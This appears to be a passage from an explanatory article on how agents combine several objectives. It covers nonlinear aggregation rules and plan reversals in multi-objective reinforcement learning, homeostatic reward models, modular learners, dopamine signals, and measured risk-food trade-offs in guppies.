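The problem can also occur with smooth rules, which lack the Chebyshev rule's corner where the worst objective changes. Rodriguez-Soto uses the same journey with the smooth, strictly increasing rule $\sqrt{x^2+1} + y/20$, where $x$ is food and $y$ is safety. Under this rule, the rich patch scores higher at the start, by 4.17 to 4.16, but the sheltered patch scores higher at the second stop, by 3.24 to 3.21. He proves that no policy, random or otherwise, is best from both places.

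Plans can reverse under the average of utilities even with only one objective. Suppose an animal collects 10 portions of food and must then choose between 19 more for certain and a coin toss between 10 and 30 more. The value of food rises slowly up to 10 portions, very steeply from 10 to 20, and fairly steeply after that, as it might for an animal that needs about 20 portions to survive. In Rodriguez-Soto's version of this curve, the animal prefers the coin toss at the start, with an average utility of 300 against 290 for the certain 19, because it will have at least 20 portions either way. If it ignores the 10 portions it already has when it comes to choose, it prefers the certain 19, with a utility of 181 against an average of 155 for the coin toss.

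Rodriguez-Soto calls policies that look best at the start but not later "contradictory" and notes that most algorithms would never detect them because they evaluate a policy only from the starting state. A designer who uses such an algorithm to find the best policy gets no warning that the agent would choose differently if it reconsidered halfway. An agent that commits to its plan avoids the reversal, but it also needs a plan for anything unexpected along the way.

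### Remembering what has been collected

The other fix, which thresholded Q-learning also needed, is to let the agent remember what it has collected. At the second stop, a forager that counts the portion it is carrying compares totals of (3, 20) and (4, 1), as it did at the start, so it keeps to its plan.

Peng and colleagues build this memory into the standard recursion for planning. Suppose a run lasts $T$ steps, $t$ of them remain, and the agent has collected the rewards $\mathbf{R}$ so far. The best achievable average of utilities from state $s$ is then

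$$V(s, \mathbf{R}, t) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; V\big(s',\; \mathbf{R} + \gamma^{T-t}\,\mathbf{r}(s,a),\; t-1\big), \qquad V(s, \mathbf{R}, 0) = u(\mathbf{R}).$$

At each step, the agent adds the new rewards to its running totals, and it applies the rule $u$ to those totals only when the run ends. In one example, the rule is a product, and the agent can collect either (1, 1) or (10, 0) in the rest of the run. If it considered only future rewards, it would choose (1, 1), whose product is 1, over (10, 0), whose product is 0. But if it has already collected (0, 10), the final totals would be (1, 11) or (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so it should choose (10, 0).

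The agent also has to keep track of time when rewards are discounted. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) note in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work on multi-objective Q-learning had overlooked this. Suppose an agent that maximizes the product of its two reward totals has collected (2, 3) and can add either (1, 1) or (1.9, 0). If the new rewards count in full, the products are 12 and 11.7, so it should choose (1, 1). If the same choice comes later, when new rewards count for only half, the products are 8.75 and 8.85, so it should choose (1.9, 0).

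Remembering the collected totals takes a lot of computation, because the agent needs a separate decision for every combination of state, time and totals, and with discounting the totals can take a huge number of values. Peng and colleagues round the totals down to a grid with spacing $\alpha$. For $d$ objectives and $T$ steps, the computing time then grows in proportion to $(T/\alpha)^d$. With 100 steps and a spacing of 1, that factor is ten thousand for two objectives and ten billion for five.

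They prove that the resulting policy comes as close to the best as the designer likes if the grid is fine enough, but only for rules where a small change in the totals always makes a small change in the score. This includes taking the minimum but excludes rules that jump at a threshold, because rounding could put a total on the wrong side of the threshold.

Their main test was a simulated taxi that serves several queues of passengers, with each queue as a separate objective. To serve two neighbourhoods equally, the taxi must at first pick up passengers where it is and later drive away from the same spot, so it can't choose its actions from its location alone. With five queues and the geometric mean as the rule, the method scored 2.31, while the best competing method, which also remembers past rewards, scored 1.18. An equally weighted sum scored zero, presumably because it left at least one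 queue unserved.

The method didn't always score highest. With two queues and the minimum as the rule, it scored 3.0, while a simple rotation between plans for the separate queues scored 4.07. An exactly optimal plan would score at least as high as the rotation, so the method's approximations probably explain the gap. The tests show that memory helps when a rule applies to totals, but they don't show how well the method works under chance, because moves and rewards in the test worlds weren't random.

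### When no plan is best

A best plan may not exist, even from the starting state, although we have assumed so far that one does. Suppose the forager chooses at random between one unit of food and one unit of safety, taking the food with probability $p$. Its rule gives half a point per unit of food, one point per unit of safety, and a bonus of 1 point if it gets any food. Under the utility of averages, it scores $2 - p/2$ for every $p$ above zero, so a probability of 1% scores 1.995 and a probability of 0.1% scores 1.9995. Lowering $p$ raises the score as long as $p$ stays above zero, but at zero the forager loses the bonus and scores only 1, so no value of $p$ is best.

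The jump at zero causes this problem. Rodriguez-Soto proves that if the rule is continuous (has no jumps), then in any problem with finitely many states and actions, some policy achieves the highest utility of averages from any given starting state. This is because the reachable averages form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function reaches its maximum on such a set. The agent may have to choose its actions at random, but it needs no memory. The product, the minimum and the Chebyshev rule are all continuous, so each has a best policy for any given starting state.

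Under the average of utilities, a jump in the rule can make an agent postpone a choice forever. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, an agent can collect either 1 unit of one good or 1,000 of another at every step, forever, with a discount factor of 0.1. The rule adds the two discounted totals if the agent has some of each good, and gives a slightly negative score otherwise. If the agent takes the single unit once and the 1,000 units at every other step, it scores about 112 by taking the single unit at the first step, about 1,011 at the second and about 1,101 at the third. Waiting one more step always raises the score, but an agent that never takes the single unit scores below zero.

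This example works only if the run never ends. If the forager knew which day was its last, it could take the unit then, and Peng and colleagues' recursion would find that plan. With a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions, the agent always has a best action at the last step, then at the one before it, and so on back to the start.

For endless runs with a continuous rule, Rodriguez-Soto claims that some policy without memory is also best under the average of utilities, provided that policies without memory can produce every possible return. He conjectures that they can but doesn't prove it. Even if they can, his proof seems to identify only the best policy among those without memory, and a policy with memory can do better. Suppose an agent chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, and scores the minimum of its totals. Its best policy without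 memory is to toss a fair coin at each step, which scores about 4.1 on average. If it remembers its last choice and alternates, it scores about 4.7.

The rule has to satisfy stricter conditions for one policy to be best from every state. Rodriguez-Soto proves that such a policy always exists under the utility of averages if the rule is a weighted sum or any strictly increasing function of one. The exponential of a weighted sum, for example, is nonlinear but ranks averages in the same order as the weighted sum. Under the average of utilities, he proves this only for weighted sums, with or without an added constant. Other rules may still have such a policy in particular problems, and he leaves open which ones.

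### Learning one step at a time

An agent that learns by trial and error has to discover its plan from experience, and the usual algorithms settle each choice separately. With a nonlinear rule, that can go wrong even in a very small world. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, studied a task called Space Traders, in which a ship makes a delivery to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take one of three routes:

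| Route | Outward leg: success, average time | Return leg: success, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 12 | 100%, 10 |
| Direct | 90%, 5.5 | 90%, 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85%, 0 | 85%, 0 |

The agent should finish as quickly as possible while completing at least 88% of its missions. A success rate is only meaningful over many runs, so the threshold applies to averages. The best plan is to go out by the direct route and return by the indirect one, with a 90% success rate and an average time of 14.5. Going out indirectly and returning directly is equally reliable but takes 19.9. Taking the indirect route both ways also meets the threshold but takes 22, and the other six plans fall below 88%.

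Ding and colleagues trained a thresholded multi-objective Q-learner in 20 runs of 20,000 missions each. It found the best plan in one run. In 13 runs it ended with the slower plan that goes out indirectly.

This happens because the direct route from the second planet succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the target, and is faster than the indirect one, so the agent takes it. That calculation leaves out the missions that failed on the outward leg. If the agent also went out directly, only 81% of its missions would succeed, so it makes the outward leg safe, although it would have done better to make the return leg safe instead.

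Remembering past rewards doesn't help here. The agent gets credit for success only when it returns home, so at the second planet it has earned no reward for success, whichever route it took. It lacks information about the runs in which it never arrived.

Noise caused a separate problem because the agent's estimates kept shifting with its recent luck, and a lucky streak could lift a poor plan above the threshold. Two of the 20 runs ended with a plan that succeeds only 85% of the time. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, so that late results had little effect, the agent chose the same wrong plan in all 20 runs.

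They tried three remedies:

| Method | Best plan found, constant learning rate | Best plan found, falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty for each failure | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Statistics from all runs | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Choosing a whole plan in advance | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

A penalty for failure makes the agent's memory reflect the risk of the outward leg. But when the researchers put an extra state between the direct route and the failure, which delayed the penalty, the agent never found the best plan in 20 runs. The agent with statistics from all runs also estimated the outcomes of missions that didn't reach its current state. It failed in all 20 runs once the researchers swapped the durations of the two legs, because its statistics included missions in which it had explored at random.

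Choosing a whole plan in advance removes the cause of the error, and with a falling learning rate it worked every time. The agent has only nine plans to compare with three actions and two states, but it would have 59,049 with ten states, so the result is more useful for explaining the error than for fixing it.

The average of utilities has its own difficulty, which Vamplew and colleagues call *value function interference*. A multi-objective Q-learner stores the average returns for each action, but calculating the average of utilities requires the rule's score for each separate outcome, which can't be recovered from the average returns.

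In an example from Vamplew and colleagues, an agent receives a benefit and two penalties, and its score is twice the benefit minus the product of the penalties. One action always gives a benefit of 7, with penalties of either 1 and 5 or 5 and 1. Both outcomes score 14 − 5 = 9. But the agent applies the rule to the average penalties, which are 3 and 3, and calculates 14 − 9 = 5. Another action always gives a benefit of 8 and penalties of 3 and 3, which scores 16 − 9 = 7. The agent therefore prefers the second action, although it scores lower in every run. Vamplew and colleagues trained agents 100 times at each of many settings. With learning rates of 0.7 or less, all but one agent ended with the worse action. Some agents with very high learning rates chose correctly, presumably because their estimates stayed close to the latest outcome instead of the average.

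The same error can arise without any chance in the environment. Suppose the agent's first move leads to a state where it can choose between those two outcomes, one with costs of 1 and 5 and the other with costs of 5 and 1. Both score 9, so it picks between them at random. Its stored estimate for the first move then drifts towards the average of the two, which scores only 5, and the agent learns to avoid the move even though it always leads to a score of 9.

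Always breaking ties the same way reduced the share of trials with wrong results by almost 30 percentage points, but some settings still went wrong every time. The agent's preference between the two actions also changes while it is learning, which mixes their results. When the benefit of one of the tied options was lowered by 0.0001, the agent soon settled on the other and learned the right policy in almost every trial. A weighted sum would avoid the problem, because any average of two options with equal scores has that same score.

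Errors in the estimates harm choices more under nonlinear rules than under a weighted sum, even if every option has the same error. Vamplew and colleagues took the ten best policies in a version of the submarine task and added the same amount to all their estimated returns. This never changed the choice under a weighted sum, since every score rose equally. The Chebyshev rule led to some mistakes, and thresholds led to many more, which were also more serious. For example, a policy with a true time value of −14 fails a threshold of −13, but adding 2.5 to every estimate put it above the threshold and moved it from eighth place to first. All three rules did worse when the errors differed between options.

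### What a single reward can express

Weighted sums avoid all these problems because they are equivalent to a single reward at each step. Hamidi and Deacon cite a theorem by Bowling and colleagues (2023) showing that an agent's preferences can be represented by a single reward exactly when they satisfy five axioms. The agent must be able to compare any two options, and its preferences must not form a cycle. They must also satisfy continuity, which strict priority violates. The other two axioms need more explanation.

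*Independence* requires that an agent that prefers one option to another keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third option at the same odds. So if two options are both worse than B, a coin toss between them must also be worse than B. Under the utility of averages with a minimum, A and C each score 0 and B scores 4, but a coin toss between A and C scores 5. No single reward can produce this ranking, because the average reward from a coin toss lies between the averages for the two patches.

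*Temporal indifference* is, roughly, the axiom that if two futures begin with the same step, that step should only multiply the difference in their utilities by the discount factor. A product breaks this axiom even under the average of utilities. Having already collected (0, 10) turned the agent's small preference for (1, 1) over (10, 0) into a large preference for (10, 0).

| Rule | An axiom it breaks |
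|---|---|
| Weighted sum | None |
| Product or minimum, average of utilities | Temporal indifference |
| Product or minimum, utility of averages | Independence |
| Strict priority | Continuity |

Rodriguez-Soto reports that Skalse and Abate (2023) link whether any policy is best in every state to whether a weighted sum can represent the agent's ranking of policies. Hamidi and Deacon report that Miura (2022) showed that lists of rewards can express strictly more than single rewards.

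A designer may need only the best policy, which is easier to represent than the whole ranking. Suppose an agent that puts the first objective strictly first can choose between (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The score $10x + y$ correctly picks (1, 1), but it wrongly ranks a mixture averaging (0.99, 1) above (1, 0). Rodriguez-Soto proves that a function with the same best policies exists whenever the agent's preferences are complete, contain no cycles and have a best policy in each state. But his proof builds the function by giving the best policies high numbers and all others zero, so the designer would already need to know which policies are best.

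Defenders of Sutton's reward hypothesis, that a single reward is always enough, can answer these results by arguing that the agent's state should include whatever matters to its goals. If the state includes the totals collected so far, a single reward can express any average-of-utilities rule over a fixed number of steps. For a product, the reward at each step could be the increase in the product. A forager that goes from (2, 3) to (3, 3) would receive 9 − 6 = 3, and without discounting its rewards would add up to the final product. The hypothesis holds in this case, but it requires a much larger state.

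Maximizing the utility of averages violates independence even if the agent remembers everything that has happened in a single run. But many of these goals concern repeated runs, and a designer can treat those as one long run. If a year of commuting is one run, the average journey is a total divided by a fixed number, which the agent can track. The example of the sixteen-day forager shows how the two readings converge.

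Hamidi and Deacon accept the theorem but argue that living things violate its axioms. They say that evolution produces organisms in different niches that nobody can rank, such as grass and grasshoppers, so completeness fails. That may be true of lineages, but the completeness axiom concerns the options open to one agent, such as the places where a grasshopper could feed.

Their argument about independence, which uses the earlier risk budget, is stronger. Suppose the budget is an average risk of death of 2% a day. A rich patch offers 10 units of food at a risk of 4%, and a poor one offers 3 units at no risk. The rich patch exceeds the budget, so the animal prefers the poor one. Now suppose the animal spends half its days at home, with no food and no risk. Spending the other half at the rich patch gives an average of 5 units of food at a risk of 2%, which is within the budget, while spending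 them at the poor patch gives only 1.5 units. The animal now prefers the rich patch, so mixing both options with the same third one has reversed its preference. If animals do treat risk as a fixed budget, no single reward can represent their goal. Because an animal can die only once, treating many runs as one doesn't solve the problem.

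## Drives with set points: rewarding the reduction of need

Too much of something the body needs can harm it, whereas in the earlier sections more food was always at least as good as less. Too much or too little salt in the blood is harmful, and an animal whose temperature passes about 45°C does not recover. Physiologists describe such variables by a set point, the level the body needs, and count both shortage and excess as bad. They call the regulation of these variables homeostasis.

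Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build a reward out of set points. They start from the theory of the psychologist Clark Hull, which dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s and held that outcomes are rewarding because they reduce needs. In their version, each internal variable has a level $h_i$ and a set point $h_i^*$. The total drive is a distance from the set points,

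$$D = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m},$$

and the reward for any outcome is the fall in $D$ that it causes. An outcome that takes the body further from its set points therefore gives a negative reward. The exponents are adjustable, but Keramati and Gutkin require $n > m > 1$. (If both were 2, $D$ would be the ordinary straight-line distance.)

### Four patterns from one formula

When $n = 4$ and $m = 3$, a forager with a food deficit of 2 and no water deficit has a total drive of $16^{1/3} = 2.52$. One portion of food cuts the deficit to 1 and the drive to 1, so the portion is worth 1.52. If the forager also has a water deficit of 3, the same portion lowers the drive only from $(16 + 81)^{1/3} = 4.59$ to $(1 + 81)^{1/3} = 4.34$, and is worth about 0.25.

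| Food deficit before and after one portion | Reward, no thirst | Reward, water deficit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 1.81 | 0.86 |
| 2 to 1 | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Keramati and Gutkin derive four patterns of behaviour from the formula. The first is that larger rewards are worth more, as long as they don't overshoot the set point. From a deficit of 2, for example, two portions are worth 2.52 and one is worth 1.52. The second is that food is worth more to a hungrier animal. Both patterns appear in experiments where a rat must press a lever more times for each successive reward. Rats keep pressing for longer when they are hungrier or the rewards are larger.

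The third pattern is that an unrelated need makes food less rewarding (last column). Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. The fourth is risk aversion. From a food deficit of 2, a guaranteed portion is worth 1.52, while a coin toss that yields either no portions or two is worth 1.26 on average.

Each exponent has its own part in this. Write $d_i$ for the deficits. The reward for a very small cut in deficit $j$, per unit, is

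$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial d_j} = \frac{n}{m}\; d_j^{\,n-1} \left(\sum_i d_i^{\,n}\right)^{\frac{1}{m}-1}.$$

When $m$ is above 1, the last exponent is negative, so a rise in any other deficit lowers the reward. At $m = 1$ the bracket drops out and each need is rewarded separately. If $n$ is larger than $m$, a portion is worth more when the deficit is larger, which produces both the effect of hunger and the aversion to risk.

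The needs interact less than they may seem to. When outcomes are certain and the options share a starting point, the model ranks them by a sum of separate curves, one for each need. Suppose the forager has a food deficit of 2 and a water deficit of 3 and can take one unit of either. It picks whichever leaves $D$ lower, and the outer power $1/m$ doesn't affect that comparison. Drinking leaves $16 + 16 = 32$ inside the bracket and eating leaves $1 + 81 = 82$, so it drinks. If the forager is also cold, the cold adds the same amount to both sums, so it still drinks.

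The interaction matters when outcomes are uncertain, when they arrive over several steps, or when the forager weighs a reward against something outside the formula, such as effort. If the effort of a trek to find food is equivalent to 1 unit of drive, the forager goes when it is only hungry but stays put when it is also thirsty, even if there is no water anywhere. It isn't obvious why natural selection would favour that. The evidence about hunger and sex doesn't establish the interaction, because a hungry animal might just prefer eating to mating when it could do either. A better test would measure how hard an animal works to meet one need when it cannot meet the other.

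### Why the agent has to discount

Because the reward is a difference between two values of $D$, undiscounted rewards along any route cancel, apart from the first and last values:

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T.$$

Suppose an animal starts with a total drive of 4 and reaches its set points after three steps. On a safe route its drive goes 4, 1, 1, 0, and on a dangerous one it goes 4, 7, 7, 0. The rewards are 3, 0 and 1 on the safe route and −3, 0 and 7 on the dangerous one. Both add up to 4, so an agent that doesn't discount has no reason to avoid the danger.

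With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe route earns 3.81 and the dangerous one 2.67. Keramati and Gutkin prove that this always works out in favour of stability. For a route that ends at the set points,

$$\text{discounted rewards} = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots\right).$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so any route that maximises the rewards also minimises the discounted drive. The model also predicts that an animal offered one outcome that reduces its deviation and another that increases it by the same amount will take the helpful one first.

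Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount the future. The argument depends on defining reward as a *fall* in drive. If an agent instead received $-D$ after every step, its undiscounted total would be −2 on the safe route and −14 on the dangerous one, and it would choose correctly without discounting. In practice, the factor $1-\gamma$ also makes the difference between the routes small when $\gamma$ is close to 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the safe route yields 3.98 and the dangerous one 3.86, so an agent with noisy estimates could easily confuse them.

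### What the model explains

Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals act before they have any need. In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. The drop in temperature was large on the first day but had disappeared after eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin reproduce this with a simulated agent that can start a warming response when the cue appears. The response makes the later deviation in temperature smaller, so the agent earns more reward over the day and learns to use it.

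Another difficulty is that water pumped straight into the stomach reduces thirst but doesn't work as a reward. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it to the stomach. They stopped drinking after the same total amount by either route. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain computes the reward from an *estimate* of the drink's effect, based on taste and feel in the mouth, while the actual effect changes the body's state. This fits both results but adds an adjustable part to the theory. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes later work in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better, so the estimate can apparently improve with experience.

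The same review cites salt and water balance as a case where the model has succeeded with competing needs. Uchida and others used it to model the appetite for sodium, and Duriez and others used it to account for dopamine responses that depend on both an animal's need for sodium and the taste of salt. Gutkin helped devise the model and write the review, so this assessment is not independent.

Rewarding only the reduction of drive doesn't explain overeating, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that very tasty food also gives a fixed bonus $T$. If the drive is the squared deviation from the set point and a bite contains $K$ units of energy, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/2K$. With a bonus of 4 and bites of 1 unit, the agent behaves as if its set point were 2 units higher. It overeats but eventually stops, because each further bite takes it further above its actual set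 point. If it received only a fixed reward for each bite, it would have no reason to stop. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) cites simulations in which a plain reward for capturing food failed to produce homeostatic behaviour.

The model explains attitudes to risk less well. The 2025 review describes agents that follow it as averse to losses, and they are in the sense that, from a food deficit of 2, losing a portion raises the drive by 1.81, while gaining one lowers it by 1.52. But people often gamble to avoid a certain loss, and the model predicts the opposite. A certain loss of one portion leaves the forager with a drive of 4.33, while a coin toss between losing none and losing two leaves it with 4.43 on average, so it accepts the certain loss. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledged in 2014 that their formula didn't explain why people treat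 risk differently in gains and losses.

They also restricted the theory to rewards tied to a regulated variable, which left out social contact and novelty. Researchers have since tried to extend it. Yoshida and colleagues point to circuits in the hypothalamus that seem to regulate social contact much as others regulate hunger. They also describe versions that use deep neural networks, control robots, or model cocaine addiction with a moving set point. When internal variables affect each other, the agent may temporarily accept a larger deviation. For example, a fever moves body temperature away from its set point but helps the immune system return to normal.

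Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, extend the formula to two agents, only one of which can reach food. At each step, that agent can eat the food or pass it to its partner. When its drive covered only its own energy, it rarely shared, even when it could observe its partner's hunger. It shared when the researchers added its partner's drive to its own, with a weight of one half that they chose.

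### A target or a limit

Hamidi and Deacon doubt that needs have this form because bodily variables have lethal limits, which is also why they oppose a single reward. In their view each need is "a constraint to satisfy, not a quantity to maximize". An agent with a constraint has no reason to move closer to the set point once it is inside the limits, and nothing can make up for going outside them.

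The distance formula handles lethal limits badly because nothing in $D$ marks the deficit at which the agent dies. Suppose a food deficit of 5 is fatal, and an agent with $n = 4$ must choose between a food deficit of 5.1 with no thirst and deficits of 4.5 in both food and water. The sums inside the bracket are about 677 and 820, so the agent picks the first and dies.

Keramati and Gutkin reply, in effect, that their agents don't go near such points. They simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point, moved one unit at a time, and had to learn by trial which direction was better. An agent moves at random at first, so it is unlikely to take many steps in the same direction, and it learns from each step outwards that going outwards is punishing. Over 1,500 steps, no agent strayed further than 61 units from the set point, but that is about twice the starting distance. If the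 lethal limit had been 50, at least one agent would have died, and an agent in a world with sudden large shocks would have had less chance to learn.

Real animals seem to have targets as well as limits. The rats in the alcohol experiment survived the first day's drop in temperature, yet they learned to cancel it. A constraint could explain this only if its limits were much narrower than the lethal ones, and the narrower the limits, the more the constraint resembles a set point.

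One of Keramati and Gutkin's predictions could distinguish the two views. Suppose an animal gets 1 gram of food per lever press for an hour, and then only 0.125 grams per press. If it aims at a target, it should press in a quick burst when the first small portion leaves it short, then settle into a steady rate. If it only keeps its energy above a floor, it should switch straight to a faster steady rate. Keramati and Gutkin simulated both kinds of agent but didn't test animals.

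### One learner or several

The model combines the needs before learning. The agent computes $D$ from all its deficits, receives one reward, and learns one set of values. It could instead have a separate learner for each need, each with its own reward and value estimates, and combine those estimates only when choosing an action.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agents lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner of a square. An agent could see its own four internal levels and the resource levels in the three-by-three block around it. Each internal level began at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and fell by 0.004 per step unless the agent stood on a resource that replenished it. Each agent had one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

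The single learner was a neural network whose reward was the fall in $D$, with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. The modular agent had four smaller networks, with about the same number of adjustable parameters in total. All four received the same information, but each earned reward only for its own variable. The agent added the four networks' values for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest total.

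The first difference was in exploration. The single learner improved as Dulberg and colleagues lengthened its initial phase of random actions, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent matched or beat the best single learners when it took random actions only 1% of the time from the start. This is probably because, when the agent follows the thirst learner to water, the hunger learner gets experience of parts of the grid that it would not have chosen to visit. *Artificial Development by Reinforcement Learning Can Benefit From Multiple Motivations* makes the same observation, that exploiting one objective usually also explores for all the others.

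The second difference appeared halfway through the agents' lives, when the researchers fixed the fourth internal variable at 20, far above any value the networks had encountered. The modular agent kept its other three variables steady, while the single learner's variables drifted and did not clearly recover.

Dulberg and colleagues attribute this to modularity, but their two agents differed in more than where the combining happened. With these exponents, cutting a food deficit from 2 to 1 earns the food learner $4 - 1 = 3$, whatever the other variables are doing. The single learner also earns 3 if everything else is at its set point. Once the fourth variable is stuck 15 units too high, though, the same meal earns it only

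$$\sqrt{15^4 + 2^4} - \sqrt{15^4 + 1^4} \approx 0.03.$$

The stuck variable shrinks the reward for food about ninetyfold. The collapse could therefore come from the distance formula, in which one large unmet need reduces the reward for meeting the others, and have little to do with using one network. A single learner rewarded for the fall in the plain sum of squared deviations would have been a fairer comparison, because that sum treats the needs the same way the four separate learners do.

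The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compares the designs in a wider range of environments. It confirms that modular agents explore without outside prompting and cope better when the world changes, and finds that they keep their variables in balance more successfully as the number of needs grows. Its supporting analysis attributes the modular agents' performance to the exploration that results from having several learners and to a more efficient representation of the world. The second explanation makes sense because a learner responsible only for water can ignore much of what it sees.

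Using separate learners still leaves the problem of units and exchange rates, because the modular agent adds up their values. Adding the values can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose a forager can go straight to a patch with 6 food and 6 safety, or to a crossroads that leads to either patch A (10 food, 0 safety) or patch C (0 food, 10 safety). The food learner values the crossroads at 10 because A has 10 food, and the safety learner values it at 10 because C has 10 safety. Each value is correct only if that learner controls the next choice. The total is 20, against 12 for the balanced patch, so the forager heads for the crossroads, where it can collect only 10. Dulberg and colleagues' 2022 agents had little opportunity to make this mistake, because their discount factor of 0.5 reduced a reward five steps away to about 3% of its value.

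### What dopamine neurons report

A separate debate, much of it about dopamine, concerns whether brains combine needs early or late. On the standard account, dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If all of these neurons sent the same signal, that would fit a single learner with a single reward, which is how Keramati and Gutkin present their model.

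But in a 2024 study cited by Hamidi and Deacon, Lee and colleagues found in recordings from animals in a complex environment that individual dopamine neurons responded to different features of it. They propose that each neuron computes its own prediction error from only some of the features. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports visual responses in one group of dopamine neurons that fit this proposal, although those signals could also come from another visual area. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, found that dopamine neurons in rats fire more when a reward changes flavour or includes extra drops. It is not obvious why a signal that carried only the amount of value would change with flavour.

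This is weaker evidence for separate drives than it may seem. Lee and colleagues describe neurons that responded differently to features of the animal's surroundings but much more alike when the reward arrived. Many neurons could each handle part of predicting one combined reward. *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that the original account is too simple but can be kept if suitably extended.

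Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence that several independent pathways carry signals about the body's condition towards the dopamine system. This evidence relates more directly to needs, but it doesn't show where the needs are combined, because even a single learner has to sense hunger and thirst separately before it can compute $D$.

The two designs predict different dopamine responses when a thirsty animal gets an unexpected drop of water. If the brain rewards a fall in $D$, the response should be smaller when the animal is also hungry. If each need has its own learner and its own reward, hunger should make no difference. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by Ozawa and others, on dopamine responses that vary with an animal's balance of water and sodium, which comes close to this test. Drinking dilutes the salt in the blood, so testing hunger and thirst would give a cleaner result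 than testing water and sodium, provided the food was moist.

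## What animals give up for what: measured trade-offs

An animal's choices show how much of one good it will give up for another. An experimenter can measure this exchange rate by keeping one option the same and improving the other until the animal likes both equally. If a forager refuses a riskier patch that offers two extra portions of food but accepts it for three, then on that day it needs between two and three extra portions to make up for the added risk.

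The aggregation rules predict different results when the experimenter repeats the measurement at different levels of hunger. With fixed weights, the forager needs the same number of portions to accept the risk whether it is hungry or full. With safety strictly first, no number of portions is enough. With a nonlinear rule, such as a product or a distance from a set point, the number depends on what the forager already has, so a full forager should need more food than a hungry one to accept the same risk.

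### Guppies beside a predator

Abrahams and Dill (1989), in *A Determination of the Energetic Equivalence of the Risk of Predation*, measured danger in units of food. They let ten guppies divide themselves between two feeders, one of which carried a risk of predation. If fish know what each feeder offers and can move freely, they should spread out until none of them would gain by moving. Biologists call this an ideal free distribution. Without a predator, equal feeders should attract five fish each. With a predator, fewer fish use the risky feeder, so each of them gets a larger share of its food, and the difference between the shares is what a fish is paid for the danger:

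$$\text{price of risk} = \frac{F_{\text{risky}}}{N_{\text{risky}}} - \frac{F_{\text{safe}}}{N_{\text{safe}}}.$$

Here $F$ is the food a feeder delivers and $N$ is the number of fish using it. Suppose each feeder delivers 12 mg, with four fish at the risky feeder and six at the safe one. Each fish gets 3 mg at the risky feeder and 2 mg at the safe one, so the risk is equivalent to losing 1 mg of food per fish. If one fish moved from the safe feeder to the risky one, the five left behind would get 2.4 mg each. To attract that fish, the risky feeder would have to provide 1 mg more than this to each of its five users, or 17 mg in total.

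Abrahams and Dill measured the effect of risk on each sex in nine situations, combining three levels of risk with three levels of food. In a second experiment, they added to the risky feeder the amount of food they had calculated would offset the risk. The extra food completely offset the risk for females but not for males.

The calculation assumes that fitness rises in proportion to food. If each extra unit of food adds less fitness than the last, the calculated amount will be too small, as it was for the males. Abrahams (1987), in *Behavioural Decisions of Guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, gives a reason to expect this. Females grew faster than males on every diet, and their growth increased more when the diet improved. A week on diets that differed fourfold in energy did not affect how much males courted or how well they attracted females. A male therefore seems to have less to gain from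 an extra meal beside a predator. But the experiment used only one group of each sex, so it can't show statistically that sex caused the difference.

The results at different diet levels are also evidence against treating the risk as equivalent to a fixed amount of food. If it were always equivalent to losing 1 mg, it should affect the fish less as both feeders delivered more. At 24 mg per feeder, about 4.5 fish on average would use the risky one, up from 4. Abrahams and Dill instead found that the effect of risk was largest at the middle diet level for females and smallest at that level for males. No simple nonlinear rule predicts this pattern either, but they tested only one group of each sex, so some of it may be due to the particular fish.

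Other experiments changed the animal's hunger more directly. Abrahams cites findings that starved water bugs and hungry young salmon took more risks than well-fed ones, and that house sparrows fed in riskier places in cold weather, when they needed more energy. Neither a fixed exchange rate nor a strict priority for safety can explain these results.

### How much food is courtship worth?

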